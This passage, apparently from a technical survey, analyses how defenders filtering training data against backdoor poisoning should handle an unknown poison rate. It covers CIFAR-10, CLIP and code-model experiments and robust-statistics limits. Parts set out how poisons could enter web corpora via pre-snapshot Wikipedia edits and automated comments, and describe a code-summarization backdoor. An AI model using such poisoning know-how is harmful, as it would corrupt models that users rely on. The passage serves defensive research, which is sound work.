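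Wikipedia is open to a different attack, in which someone edits pages just before a scheduled snapshot so that the snapshot captures the edits before moderators reverse them. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens this way, or about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining corpus. That share of Dolma is roughly 1,700 times the 0.00016% that sufficed for the gibberish backdoor in the largest model. For web-scale text, the range between these rates can be too wide to suggest a single rate to assume.

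Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much poison could enter through public comment sections. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then simulated the insertion of malicious comments. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of the affected pages passed the filters that developers use to select training text. The probability that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data is therefore

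0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.13%.

At that rate, placing 250 poisons would take attempts on about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. By contrast, the same method showed that online advertisements offer almost no opportunity to place poisons, because their main content does not appear in the extracted text.

The 0.13% is a share of the crawled pages. The share of the final corpus would be higher, because the filters also discard most other pages. If all pages passed the filters at the same 5.5% rate, an attacker who reached every comment section could affect 0.034 × 0.719, or 2.4%, of the documents in the final corpus. The share of tokens would be much lower, because the inserted comments averaged only 37.5 words. For the same reason, 250 comments may not have the effect of 250 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

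### A range for one class

Suppose a class contains 5,000 images from several suppliers, the largest of which provided 400. The defender believes that at most one supplier is hostile and, based on the CIFAR-10 results, accepts up to 15 remaining poisons. The dangerous range is then 16 to 400 poisons, or 0.3% to 8% of the class. If the largest supplier had provided only 12 images, the defender would not need to filter against these attacks.

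The recall the filter needs depends on how many poisons there are. If there are m poisons and the defender can tolerate 15, the required poison recall is 1 − 15/m. Removing half is enough if there are 30 poisons, but if there are 400 the filter has to remove at least 385, a recall of just over 96%. The poisons that survive may be unusually strong, as they were with ToxicTextCLIP, so the defender needs to aim for fewer than 15.

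## What a rate set too low or too high costs

A defender may know only that a class holds between 16 and 400 poisons, but most filters take a single assumed rate. A rate set too low leaves poisons in the training set, while one set too high makes the filter discard clean examples. The harm from either mistake depends on how the filter uses the rate and how well its outlier scores rank the poisons.

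### Removal counts

A class might have 5,000 clean images and a filter that removes 1.5 times the assumed number of poisons. If the attacker planted 500 poisons and the defender assumes 125, the filter removes 187 images and leaves at least 313 poisons, more than enough for a strong backdoor. If the attacker planted 125 and the defender assumes 500, the filter removes 750 images, at least 625 of them clean.

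The table is for a perfect ranking, in which every poison scores higher than every clean image. A worse ranking leaves more poisons in the data and removes more clean images.

| Poisons planted | 125 assumed (187 removed) | 250 assumed (375 removed) | 500 assumed (750 removed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 0 poisons left, 62 clean images lost | 0 left, 250 lost | 0 left, 625 lost |
| 250 | 63 left, 0 lost | 0 left, 125 lost | 0 left, 500 lost |
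| 500 | 313 left, 0 lost | 125 left, 0 lost | 0 left, 250 lost |

Removing 1.5 times the assumed number of poisons gives the defender some margin. With a perfect ranking, the filter removes every poison if the assumed number is at least two thirds of the true number. Below that, poison recall is at most 1.5 times the assumed number divided by the true number, so a defender who assumes a quarter of the true number can remove at most 37.5% of the poisons.

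Overestimating the poison rate removes more clean data when the defender doesn't know the target class. The 2018 spectral-signature filter removes the same number of examples from every class. If the defender assumes 500 poisons per class, it discards 750 images from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, or 7,500 in total. If there are really 125 poisons, all in one class, at least 7,375 of the discarded images are clean, or 14.75% of the clean dataset. SPECTRE filters only one class, so it would discard 750 images. But if it picks the wrong class, all 750 are clean and all 125 poisons stay in the training data.

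### SPECTRE with different removal counts

Hayase and colleagues tested whether the factor of 1.5 matters for SPECTRE. They used three attacks, with 500 one-pixel, 250 two-pixel and 125 three-pixel poisons, and varied how many examples the filter removed, from zero to twice the number of poisons. Once the filter had removed as many examples as there were poisons, removing more barely changed the recall.

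This result reflects a very good ranking, with almost every poison that the filter could catch near the top of the list. With the usual factor of 1.5, SPECTRE caught all 500 one-pixel poisons, 237 of the 250 two-pixel poisons and 122 of the 125 three-pixel poisons. The few it missed probably ranked far down among the clean images, so removing slightly more images would not catch them.

Hayase and colleagues apparently changed only the final removal count and still gave the robust estimator the true rate, so the experiment does not show that SPECTRE tolerates a wrong assumed rate. A wrong rate also changes the estimate of the clean covariance, and possibly the number of dimensions and the choice of class, so the ranking may get worse. The tested range is also narrow. If the filter removes 1.5 times the assumed number of poisons, removing twice as many examples as there are poisons corresponds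 to an assumed rate only a third too high. A defender who assumes 500 poisons when there are 125 removes six times as many examples as there are poisons.

On harder attacks, the ranking can fail even with the true rate. When Hayase and colleagues used 125 three-pixel poisons to make a network classify deer as automobiles, SPECTRE removed 187 clean automobile images and no poisons. Removing the same number of images at random would have caught four or five poisons on average. When the same attack targeted dogs to be classified as cats, the filter removed only one poison.

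### Estimators with different assumed rates

In robust estimation theory, the guarantees no longer apply if the assumed rate is below the true one, and the estimate's error can be arbitrarily large. If the assumed rate is too high, the guarantees hold but become weaker. For the Gaussian mean filter, whose error is of order τ√log(1/τ), raising the assumed rate τ from 1% to 10% makes the bound about seven times larger.

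To measure the effect of assuming a wrong rate, Anderson and Phillips corrupted 20% of each dataset and varied the assumed rate from 1% to 46%. The datasets were synthetic Gaussian samples with several kinds of covariance. The researchers corrupted the data either by adding outliers or by deleting the most extreme points in one direction.

The eigenvalue filter and the quantum entropy filter gave nearly the same error at every assumed rate. Both treat the rate as a rough guide and keep pruning until the data pass a stopping test. At an assumed rate of 1%, the quantum entropy filter discards 0.5% of the remaining examples per round and needs about 45 rounds to remove 20% of the data. At 46%, it discards 23% in the first round.

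Two methods that cap removals did worse when the assumed rate was too low. Gradient descent on the examples' weights can eliminate at most twice the assumed fraction, so at an assumed rate of 5% it can eliminate only 10% of the data, when 20% was corrupted. A version of the quantum entropy filter stops once it has removed more than twice the assumed fraction. Overestimates hurt neither method, because a higher cap allows more removals but doesn't require them.

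Methods that must discard a fixed share had the opposite weakness. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops the assumed fraction from each end of every coordinate, so at an assumed rate of 46% it averages only the middle 8% of the values. Anderson and Phillips also tested a simplified version of an algorithm by Lee and Valiant, which roughly estimates the mean and discards the assumed share of examples farthest from it. In two of the four settings, both methods got worse as the assumed rate rose, eventually becoming less accurate than a plain average of the corrupted data. They also got worse on clean data, where the other methods that use an assumed rate stayed about as accurate as the plain average.

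These results are encouraging for filters with soft settings, but they don't carry over directly to backdoors. The two stable filters used the corrected stopping threshold, which, unlike the original, does not depend on the assumed rate. Anderson and Phillips also measured the distance between the estimated and true means, which can be small even when many poisons remain. They did not test a range of assumed rates for the robust covariance filter that SPECTRE uses.

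### The rate also affects which directions to use

A wrong rate can make a filter rank examples badly as well as remove the wrong number of them. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Signature in Code Backdoor Detection, how far are we?*, studied this for models that write short summaries of Python functions. The backdoor made the models describe any function containing a trigger as loading safely from the disk. The trigger was a fixed piece of dead code, dead code generated at random from a grammar, or variables renamed to suit each function. The researchers poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the whole dataset.

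The researchers tried 28 versions of the spectral-signature filter on each of the nine combinations of trigger and poison rate. Each version used representations from one of two code models, CodeBERT or CodeT5, scored the examples along between 1 and 50 of the directions in which those representations vary most, and removed 10% or 15% of the data. The researchers also filtered the test inputs, and counted an attack as successful only if a triggered input passed the filter and produced the attacker's summary. Their success rates are therefore lower than if they had filtered only the training data.

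At a poison rate of 1%, filters that used 15 or more directions mostly cut the attack success rate to 0%, while those that used fewer than ten mostly left it at 100%. At 5%, a few directions worked better, and three gave an average attack success rate of 39% using CodeT5 and 58% using CodeBERT. At 10%, two directions gave the lowest averages, 71% and 74%.

This is probably because rare poisons add little variance. If poisons make up a fraction p of the data and their mean lies a distance Δ from the clean mean, they add p(1 − p)Δ² to the variance along the line joining the two means. For the same distance, this is about nine times larger at 10% than at 1%. The direction that reveals the poisons can therefore rank low by variance when they are rare, but it ranks near the top when they are common, and using more directions then mainly adds variation among the clean examples.

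At a 1% poison rate, filters that used too few directions usually failed, even though they removed 10 or 15 times as many examples as there were poisons. The common default of ten directions also did badly at higher rates. Against the grammar-based trigger at 5%, it left the attack's success rate at 100%, while the best setting reduced it to 4.3%. A defender who assumes a high rate and uses three directions will probably miss a 1% attack, and one who assumes a low rate and uses 20 may miss a 5% attack.

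Averaged across all the settings, the attack success rate was about 24% lower when the filter removed 15% of the data than when it removed 10%. If the poison rate is 10%, removing 10% of the data catches every poisoned example only if the filter ranks all of them as more suspicious than every clean example.

Le and colleagues suggest a rough way to tell high rates from low ones when the attacker has poisoned the test data too. A backdoored model reproduces the attacker's summary exactly on the poisoned test examples, which raises its BLEU score, a measure of how closely a summary matches a reference. With the grammar-based trigger, the score rose from 17.5 for a clean model to 18.0 at a 1% poison rate, 21.5 at 5% and 25.6 at 10%. A score well above the published benchmark therefore suggests a high rate, but a normal score does not rule out a low rate. The method does not work if the test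 data are clean.

They also found that poison recall was a poor guide to whether the attack survived. Its rank correlation with the defence's success was 0.31, compared with 0.76 for the share of the retained data that was clean. Recall doesn't account for the initial number of poisons. Removing 90% of them leaves poisons equal to 0.1% of the original dataset if the poison rate was 1%, but 1% of it if the rate was 10%. The gap between the two correlations was just as wide among settings with the same 5% poison rate. This is harder to explain, because the two measures should then rank the settings in almost the same order.

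### Removing far more than the poison

On web data, greatly overestimating the poison rate can do little harm. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, trained CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on 2.3 million image-caption pairs from the web. They tested nine attacks, with 0.01% to 0.1% of the dataset poisoned, or about 230 to 2,300 pairs. Their filter scored each image by how isolated its representation was compared with those of its nearest neighbours. They removed the 10% of pairs with the highest scores, at least 100 times the number of poisoned pairs, and retrained the model.

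The attack success rate fell from between 67% and 100% to below 1% for seven of the nine attacks. It was still 9.6% for an attack that used a photo filter as its trigger, and 15% for one that combined several triggers and targets. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, changed by between −1.0 and +0.5 percentage points. Removing less data also worked, with 1% enough to stop an attack that used a small patch as its trigger and 5% to 10% enough for the others.

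Even 1% of the data was about 100 times the number of patch poisons. The ranking was excellent, with a randomly chosen poison ranking above a randomly chosen clean pair 99.86% of the time. But in a dataset of 2.3 million pairs, the remaining 0.14% means that about 3,200 clean pairs ranked above each poison on average. A filter that knew the true rate and removed 1.5 times the number of poisons would have discarded only about 345 pairs and could have missed many of the poisons. At very low poison rates, a defender has to remove a fraction of the data much larger than the poison rate, even when they know that rate exactly.

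Removing too much data probably did so little harm because many of the outliers were useless. Huang and colleagues found placeholder images with a notice that the original was no longer available, still paired with the old captions. They also found 798 similar pictures of birthday cakes with an identical caption, which had created an apparently unintentional backdoor. A curated dataset such as CIFAR-10 contains less of this material, so removing 10% of its images might do more harm.

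Filtering may also have caused losses that didn't show up in the ImageNet score. Huang and colleagues tested the retrained models' representations by training simple classifiers on them. After filtering against one attack with several triggers, accuracy fell from 54.4% to 47.1% on a set of food photographs and from 74.2% to 68.0% on CIFAR-10, while the model's direct ImageNet accuracy rose slightly. For the six single-trigger attacks, neither the food nor the CIFAR-10 accuracy changed by more than 1.6 points, so the larger drops may reflect an unlucky training run. They still show why a defender should check more than one measure of accuracy.

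The right number of neighbours to use in the score also depends on the poison rate. Huang and colleagues compared each image with its 16 nearest neighbours in a random batch of 2,048. This detected the patch trigger almost perfectly at poison rates up to 5%. At 10%, a random poison outranked a random clean image only 65% of the time. A batch then contained about 205 poisons, enough for them to be one another's nearest neighbours and no longer look isolated. Using 256 neighbours, more than the expected number of poisons, restored nearly perfect detection. The larger number also worked at low rates, so it is safer to guess high when choosing the number of neighbours.

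### Does removing clean images strengthen an attack?

In one experiment by Hayase and colleagues, filtering appeared to make the attack stronger. They applied the 2018 filter to a class with 125 one-pixel poisons, and it removed 187 clean deer images and no poisons. After retraining, the attack success rate rose from 63% to 83%. Removing the clean images raised the poison rate within the class only from 2.44% to 2.53%, too small a change to explain the 20-point rise.

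Other attacks became weaker after the same mistake. With 125 three-pixel poisons, the filter again removed only clean images, but the attack's success rate fell from 62% to 35%. With 250, it fell from 91% to 37%. The 37% may be a misprint, because the table gives the same figure for test images with only one of the three pixels, which usually have a much lower success rate.

In 22 cases in Hayase and colleagues' tables, the 2018 filter removed no poisons and the undefended attack had succeeded at least 10% of the time. After filtering, the attack's success rate rose in 14 of these cases and fell in 8, with a median change of about half a percentage point. Each figure comes from a single retraining run, so the jump to 83% looks more like variation between runs than a regular effect of deleting clean images. The more dependable harm from such a failure is that the defender loses clean data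 and still has every poison.

### When it is safer to guess high

If the filter ranks poisons well, overestimating the poison rate usually does less damage than underestimating it. A few dozen extra poisons left in the data can make a failed attack succeed, while losing a few hundred clean images may have little effect on accuracy. In an attack on the automobile class with 500 three-pixel poisons, the 2018 filter removed none of the poisons and 750 clean automobile images, 15% of the class. The retrained network's accuracy on clean test images stayed within the 91% to 92.5% range that Hayase and colleagues report for all their experiments with different pairs of classes.

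This advantage disappears as the ranking gets worse. With 250 one-pixel poisons among the deer images, SPECTRE and the 2018 filter each removed 375 images. SPECTRE caught 249 poisons, so removing more images could have caught at most one more. The 2018 filter caught 103, leaving 147 among the remaining 4,875 images. If those 147 were ranked at random among the remaining images, reducing them to 15 would mean discarding about 4,380 more images, or 90% of what was left. Raising the assumed rate is worthwhile only while the next examples in the ranking include enough poisons to justify losing the clean ones.

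If the poisons score lower than typical clean images, removing more examples can be counterproductive. Each clean image removed slightly raises the poison rate of the remaining data, and the filter reaches the poisons only after discarding most of the class. A defender can't detect this from the removal count, because the filter discards the same number of examples whether or not they are poisons.

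### Which clean examples disappear

Outlier filters remove the examples that look least like the rest of their class, so they thin out the clean data unevenly and may remove rare but legitimate kinds of example. Suppose 100 of the 5,000 clean images in a class show an unusual variety of the object. A filter that wrongly removes 625 clean images removes 12.5% of them, but it could remove all 100 of the unusual ones.

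The loss would barely change overall accuracy. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so a variety that makes up 2% of one class accounts for 20 of the 10,000 test images. If the retrained network misclassified all 20, its accuracy would fall by at most 0.2 percentage points. The CIFAR-10 and CLIP results are averages over whole test sets, so the small drops in accuracy don't rule out large drops for rare groups. A defender who cares about such a group should measure its share of the removed examples and the model's accuracy on it.

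Le and colleagues looked for patterns in their filter's mistakes on code. At a 5% poison rate, the poisons that the CodeBERT version missed averaged 164 tokens, compared with 126 for those it caught. With CodeT5, the missed poisons were shorter, averaging 44 tokens compared with 59 for those caught. This reversal suggests that the choice of representation affects which examples the filter gets wrong. The clean functions that the filter wrongly flagged averaged 107 tokens with CodeBERT and 73 with CodeT5. Without the corresponding figures for the clean functions it kept, these averages don't show whether it was more likely to remove long or short ones.

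A defender can reduce the harm from false alarms by discarding only the labels of suspicious examples. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2022) first trains a network's feature extractor on the images without labels, then trains a classifier on those features with all the labels. The features of a truck labelled "deer" still resemble those of other trucks, so the classifier has a high loss on it. The method keeps the labels of a chosen percentage of examples, those with the lowest loss, and uses the rest as unlabelled data when fine-tuning the whole network. A clean image wrongly flagged as suspicious therefore still helps to train the features. The defender can discard the labels of a large share of the data, because the method needs very few poisons among the examples that keep their labels but doesn't need to separate clean from poisoned examples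 exactly.

*DLP* (Ying and Wu, 2023) also leaves uncertain examples unlabelled, but selects examples by how confidently a partly trained network predicts them. Networks learn a trigger faster than they learn ordinary classes, so the most confidently predicted examples tend to be poisons. The method treats a fixed share of the dataset, taken from the most confidently predicted examples, as poison and trains the network to forget it. It trusts the labels of the least confidently predicted examples in each class. Because the poison rate is unknown, Ying and Wu expect some poisons to escape, and they warn that ordinary fine-tuning on all the remaining labels would restore the backdoor.

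Setting that share too high does different harm from an outlier filter that removes too much. If the share is 1% of a 50,000-image dataset with 125 poisons, the network is trained to forget 500 images, at least 375 of them clean. These are the clean images that are easiest for it to classify, so the harm falls first on typical examples rather than rare ones.

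## What the data can and cannot reveal about the rate

A defender has to guess the poison rate because even unlimited training data do not determine it. At best, the data give a lower limit, and only to a defender who knows what clean data look like.

### Every larger rate also fits

Under Huber's model, a class has the distribution F = (1 − ε)P + εN, with P for the clean data and N for the attacker's. Take any larger rate ε′ and give the attacker the distribution

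N′ = (εN + (ε′ − ε)P) / ε′.

This is a mixture of N and P with positive weights that sum to 1, so the attacker could have used it. Substituting it into the model gives

(1 − ε′)P + ε′N′ = (1 − ε′)P + εN + (ε′ − ε)P = (1 − ε)P + εN = F.

Suppose a deer class holds 5,000 clean images and 250 trucks with a trigger. The attacker may have supplied only the trucks, or the trucks and 250 of the clean deer images. The poison rate differs between these cases but the data are the same, so no test can tell them apart. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, point out that the data cannot even rule out a rate of 100%.

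Much of this ambiguity is harmless, because ordinary deer photographs with correct labels do not plant a backdoor, even if an attacker supplied them. A defender mainly needs to know the smallest poison rate consistent with the data, which is the share of the class that cannot be clean.

### The smallest rate that fits

Suppose the defender knows P exactly. Huber's attacker adds examples but deletes none, so every set A of possible examples satisfies F(A) ≥ (1 − ε)P(A). Rearranging gives ε ≥ 1 − F(A)/P(A). Each set therefore gives a lower limit on the rate, and the highest of these limits is

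ε_min = 1 − inf F(A)/P(A),

where the infimum runs over all sets with P(A) > 0. No argument from the data can raise this limit. If c is the infimum and is below 1, then F − cP is never negative, so (F − cP)/(1 − c) is a valid distribution for the attacker, and the rate 1 − c fits the data.

If a region holds 50% of the clean distribution but only 46% of the observed class, at least 8% of the class is poison. Poisons take up part of the class and so reduce the share of everything else. This reduction is easiest to measure where there are no poisons, so the evidence comes from regions with fewer examples than the clean distribution predicts, rather than regions with more.

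The minimum rate calculated from representations can be lower than the minimum calculated from the images, but never higher. Every set of representations corresponds to a set of images, but many sets of images correspond to no set of representations. If the network maps a poison and a clean image to the same vector, the defender cannot use the representations to distinguish them.

### When the minimum is the true rate

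Statisticians call the task of estimating ε from a sample of F and a sample of P mixture proportion estimation. It also arises when a classifier has to learn from labelled positive examples and unlabelled ones. Blanchard and colleagues proved that the minimum equals the true rate if N is not itself a mixture that contains some of P. This condition is called irreducibility. When it fails, the minimum is too low, by an amount that follows from a formula in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023):

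ε_min = ε(1 − inf N(A)/P(A)).

If the attacker's distribution gives every set at least 30% of the probability that the clean distribution gives it, the minimum is at most 70% of the true rate.

*Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) notes that irreducibility can hold even when clean and poisoned data overlap everywhere. For example, two Gaussians with different means satisfy it if the clean variance is at least as large as the poisoned variance. To see how a larger poisoned variance breaks the condition, suppose clean data have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while poisons have mean 1 and standard deviation 2. The poisons' density is then at least 42% of the clean density everywhere, so if the true rate is 10%, the lowest rate consistent with the data is only 5.8%.

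For the one-pixel attack, the raw images satisfy irreducibility because every poisoned image carries the trigger and some clean images do not. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot pick out the images without it, and the representations of poisoned and clean images may overlap.

### Limits from a finite sample

Blanchard and colleagues also showed how to calculate a lower confidence limit from a trusted clean sample and a suspect one. They use a family of classifiers to separate the two samples. Each classifier marks out a region, and the method compares the share of each sample that falls in that region, allowing for sampling error. The limit is valid whatever the clean and poisoned distributions are, and with a rich enough sequence of families it converges to the minimum as both samples grow.

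The allowance for sampling error can be very large. In their convergence theorem it is

3√((V log(n + 1) − log(δ/2)) / n),

where n is the sample size, δ is the accepted failure probability and V is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the family of classifiers is. With 5,000 examples in each sample, δ = 5% and V = 1, the allowance is 0.15. Even if a classifier separated the poisons perfectly, this limit would stay at zero unless the poison rate exceeded about 30%.

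The allowance is large because it covers every classifier in the family. A defender who fixes one region in advance can use a much smaller one. Suppose the region holds 95% of the clean distribution and none of the 250 poisons in a class of 5,250 examples. The estimated poison rate is then 4.8%, with a 95% lower confidence limit of about 4.1%. If the defender has to estimate the region's share of the clean distribution from 500 trusted examples, the lower limit falls to about 3.0%.

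Blanchard and colleagues proved that no method valid for all distributions ever gives a useful upper confidence limit, unless the data can take only finitely many values. This is because an attacker's examples could follow the clean distribution but never fall in a region that holds one in a billion clean examples. Irreducibility would then hold, so infinite data would reveal the true rate, but a sample of 5,000 would almost certainly contain no sign of the poison, even if the rate were 90%.

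For the same reason, an estimate of the rate can converge arbitrarily slowly. *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions* (2016) describes a stronger condition that restores the usual 1/√n convergence, where n is the size of the smaller sample. The condition requires a region where clean examples occur with some fixed probability and poisons never do. Gaussian poisons shifted by half a standard deviation satisfy irreducibility but not this condition. Their density falls below a tenth of the clean density only beyond 4.4 standard deviations from the clean mean, on the side away from the poisons, where a class of 5,000 would have 0.03 clean examples on average.

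The upper end of the range therefore has to come from outside the data, for example from supplier records.

### When the clean data's spread is unknown

A defender who knows nothing about the clean distribution P cannot rule out that the whole class is clean, so the lowest possible poison rate is zero. Knowing the shape of P but not its spread may not help. Suppose the observed data follow a Gaussian with standard deviation 1. They could all be clean, or 90% could come from a clean Gaussian with standard deviation 0.9 and the attacker could have supplied the rest. The second case is possible because the narrower density, multiplied by 0.9, never exceeds the observed one. Likewise, if the clean standard deviation could be 5% smaller than the observed one, the poison rate could be 5%.

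*Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* (Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar, 2022) gives a simpler example with two possible clean distributions. One puts all its probability at 0. The other puts 90% at 0 and 10% at the point 21t, where t is a small positive number. If the first is the clean distribution, an attacker who controls slightly more than 10% of the data can make the sample look as if it came from the second. The defender cannot tell whether the small group at 21t is poison or an unusual kind of clean example.

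No single estimate of the mean can meet the ideal error bound under both explanations. That bound is Cσ√ε + t, where σ is the clean standard deviation, ε is the poison rate and C is any constant. If the small group is poison, σ is 0 and the true mean is 0, so the estimate must be at most t. If the small group is clean, ε is 0 and the true mean is 2.1t, so the estimate must be at least 1.1t.

Knowing either the spread or the rate would solve the problem. A defender with a tight upper bound on the rate can trim that share from each end of the data. With a tight upper bound on the standard deviation, the defender can keep removing the example farthest from the mean until the remaining spread is plausible. Both methods reach the best possible error, of order σ√ε. When only the rate is unknown, Jain and colleagues can estimate the mean almost as well as if they knew the rate.

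The same ambiguity arises when 500 of 5,000 deer images form a tight cluster, because those 500 may be poisons or photographs of deer in snow. The representations alone do not show which they are, but a person might be able to tell by looking at the images.

### How much wider a confidence interval becomes

An estimate of the clean mean can be accurate even though the defender cannot tell how accurate it is. Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, studied this for Gaussian data with a known standard deviation of 1 under Huber's model. The sample median has an error of order 1/√n + ε, the best possible, and calculating it does not require the rate. If the defender knows ε, an interval of that width around the median is a valid confidence interval. If the defender knows only that ε is between 0 and 5%, the shortest valid interval has a width of order

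1/√log n + 1/√log(1/ε).

Luo and Gao proved that no valid interval can be shorter than this by more than a constant factor, and they used the sample quantiles to construct an interval that achieves this bound.

When the data are clean, a defender who knows this can halve the width of the interval by collecting four times as many examples. A defender who doesn't know it needs log n to quadruple, which means raising the sample size to its fourth power, from 5,000 examples to about 600 trillion.

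The interval must be this wide because contamination can make one clean mean look like another. Suppose 95% of the data come from a Gaussian centred at a small distance r from 0. To make the whole sample look like a clean Gaussian centred at 0, the attacker's 5% would need the density 20φ(x) − 19φ(x − r), where φ is the standard Gaussian density. This expression is negative far out in one tail, so the imitation can't be exact. But if r is small enough, a sample of n examples is unlikely to include any points in that region.

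A smaller upper bound on the rate reduces the cost. If the defender knows that the rate is at most ε_max, Luo and Gao's general formula gives a width on clean data of order

1/√n + ε_max/√log(nε_max² + e).

For 5,000 examples and ε_max = 5%, this is 0.044. Knowing that the rate is zero would give 0.014, and assuming 5% would give 0.064. These figures leave out constant factors, which matter a lot at this sample size. On 5,000 clean examples at 95% confidence, Luo and Gao's quantile interval would be about 1.3 standard deviations wide. The median interval with an assumed rate of 5% would be 0.36 standard deviations wide. A defender with a class of this size does better to assume the upper bound.

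If ε_max is no more than 1/√n, not knowing the rate makes the result worse by at most a constant factor. For 5,000 examples, this threshold is 1.4%, or about 70 poisons. A supplier record that rules out more than 70 poisons is therefore more useful than a much larger sample.

These results depend on the tails of the clean distribution. If the clean data follow a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than the Gaussian, the attacker can imitate clean data exactly. A sample in which 95% of the data are centred at 0.05 and 5% are poison can have the same distribution as a clean sample centred at 0. The defender cannot tell the two apart even with more data, so the interval never shrinks to zero. The same is true for Gaussian data if the attacker can delete examples as well as add them, or if the defender doesn't know the standard deviation exactly, even if they know it to within a factor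 of two.

Restricting the attacker allows shorter confidence intervals. *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model* (Wang, Chai and Gao, 2026) assumes that outliers have shifted means but the same Gaussian measurement noise as clean data. This suits a laboratory that sometimes measures the wrong sample with a reliable instrument, but a backdoor attacker has no reason to comply with it. A defender also has to adopt the assumption in advance, because no interval valid for arbitrary outliers can be as short when the outliers happen to satisfy it.

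The table gives the order of the interval's width when the data are clean but the defender does not know the rate. A defender who knew the data were clean would get a width of order 1/√n in every row.

| Clean data | What the attacker can do | Width on clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, known spread | add arbitrary examples | 1/√log n |
| Gaussian, known spread | add and delete examples | does not shrink |
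| Gaussian, unknown spread | add arbitrary examples | does not shrink |
| Laplace, known spread | add arbitrary examples | does not shrink |
| Gaussian, known spread | add shifted examples with the same noise | n^(−1/4) |
| Gaussian, unknown spread | add shifted examples with the same noise | n^(−1/8) |

Representations have many dimensions, which adds a computational problem. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) extends the Gaussian result to d dimensions, where the first term becomes 1/√log(n/d), but its optimal method is too slow to run. It also shows that, for a broad class of algorithms, the number of samples or computing steps needed for a confidence set of diameter 1/√m grows at least as fast as d raised to a power proportional to m. In some problems, even a wide interval cannot adapt to an unknown rate. *Robust Confidence Intervals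 for a Binomial Proportion* (Cho, Luo and Gao, 2025) proves this for estimating the density of connections in a random network when an unknown share of the nodes is corrupted.

### Detecting poison and finding the poisons

A defender may be able to tell that a class contains poison but not which examples are poisoned. Both tasks depend on how many poisoned examples there are and how far they lie from the clean data.

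Suppose each of the 5,000 examples in a class is a poison with probability 1.24%, which gives 62 poisons on average. Along one direction, clean examples follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and poisons follow a Gaussian with mean μ = 0.5 and the same standard deviation. The defender knows all of this and wants to find out only whether the class is poisoned or entirely clean.

The chi-square divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ, limits how well any test can do. For one example it is

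ε²(e^(μ²) − 1) = 0.0124² × 0.284 = 0.0000437.

For 5,000 independent examples, the chi-squared divergence is (1 + 0.0000437)^5000 − 1, or 0.244. The total variation distance between the two possible samples is at most half the square root of this, or 0.247. For any test, the probability of a false alarm plus the probability of a miss is at least 1 minus the total variation distance, or about 0.75, compared with 1 for a test that ignores the data. The poisons are hard to detect because they add about 31 to the sum of the 5,000 values, while chance alone typically changes it by about 71.

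Sixty-two poisons were enough for the clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, so a dangerous number of poisons could go undetected if their representations were this close to the clean ones.

The table shows how the problem changes with larger shifts. The third column is the probability that an example exactly at the poisons' mean is a poison. The last column is the number of clean examples the defender would lose by discarding examples from the highest value down until about 15 poisons remained.

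| Shift in standard deviations | Summed error of the best test | Probability of being a poison | Clean examples discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | at least 0.75 | 1.4% | 2,860 |
| 1.5 | about 0.3 | 3.7% | 1,050 |
| 3 | below 0.01 | 53% | 53 |

Detection starts to become useful at a shift of about 1.5. The 0.3 figure is a normal approximation for the likelihood-ratio test, the best possible test for a defender who knows the rate and the shift. But an example at the poisons' mean is still 26 times more likely to be clean than poisoned, so the defender can suspect that a class contains poison but can't remove it without also discarding many clean examples.

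Picking out individual poisons requires a shift μ of roughly 3. If the poison rate is ε, the odds that an example at position x is a poison are ε/(1 − ε) × e^(μx − μ²/2). At the poisons' mean, where x = μ, these odds exceed 1 only when μ is greater than about √(2 log(1/ε)), which is 2.96 for a rate of 1.24%. The required shift grows slowly as poisons become rarer, reaching 3.7 at a rate of 0.1%.

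A well-known theory gives a much more optimistic answer for detection. It writes the rate as ε = n^(−β) and the shift as μ = √(2r log n), then asks what happens as n grows. Reliable detection becomes possible when r exceeds

- β − 1/2, for β between 1/2 and 3/4
- (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between 3/4 and 1.

According to *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021), Ingster found this boundary first and Jin found it independently. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) proved that one test, called higher criticism, succeeds everywhere above the boundary without being given the rate or the shift. The test compares the number of extreme values with the number expected in clean data, at many cut-offs, and takes the largest standardised excess. For weak shifts, the most informative cut-off is at twice the poisons' mean. Few poisons lie that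 far out, but clean examples thin out even faster, so the excess stands out more.

For 62 poisons among 5,000 examples, β is 0.515, which puts the boundary at a shift of 0.51, almost the same shift at which every test has a summed error of at least 0.75. The theory describes the limit of infinite data, and the errors fall very slowly near the boundary as the data grows. Donoho and Jin warn that the required samples can be enormous. In one of their examples, the rate is 1/√n and r is 0.05, well above the boundary of 0. With a million observations, the expected excess at the best cut-off is 1.64 standard deviations, while the largest excess in clean data is typically around 2.29. With ten billion, they are 2.29 and 2.50, so the signal is still weaker than the noise.

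A real defender also knows less than these calculations assume. The defender can't infer the rate from a shift in the class mean alone, because 62 poisons shifted by 1.5 move the mean as far as 31 shifted by 3. Only the shape of the tail distinguishes the two cases, and that shape depends on a few dozen examples. The defender usually doesn't know the direction of the shift either. In 20 dimensions, sampling noise alone raises the largest variance along any direction in a clean class of 5,000 from 1 to about 1.13. At a shift of 3, 62 poisons are far enough from the clean mean to pick out along a known direction, but they add only 0.11 to the variance in that direction.

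## Telling a clean class from a contaminated one

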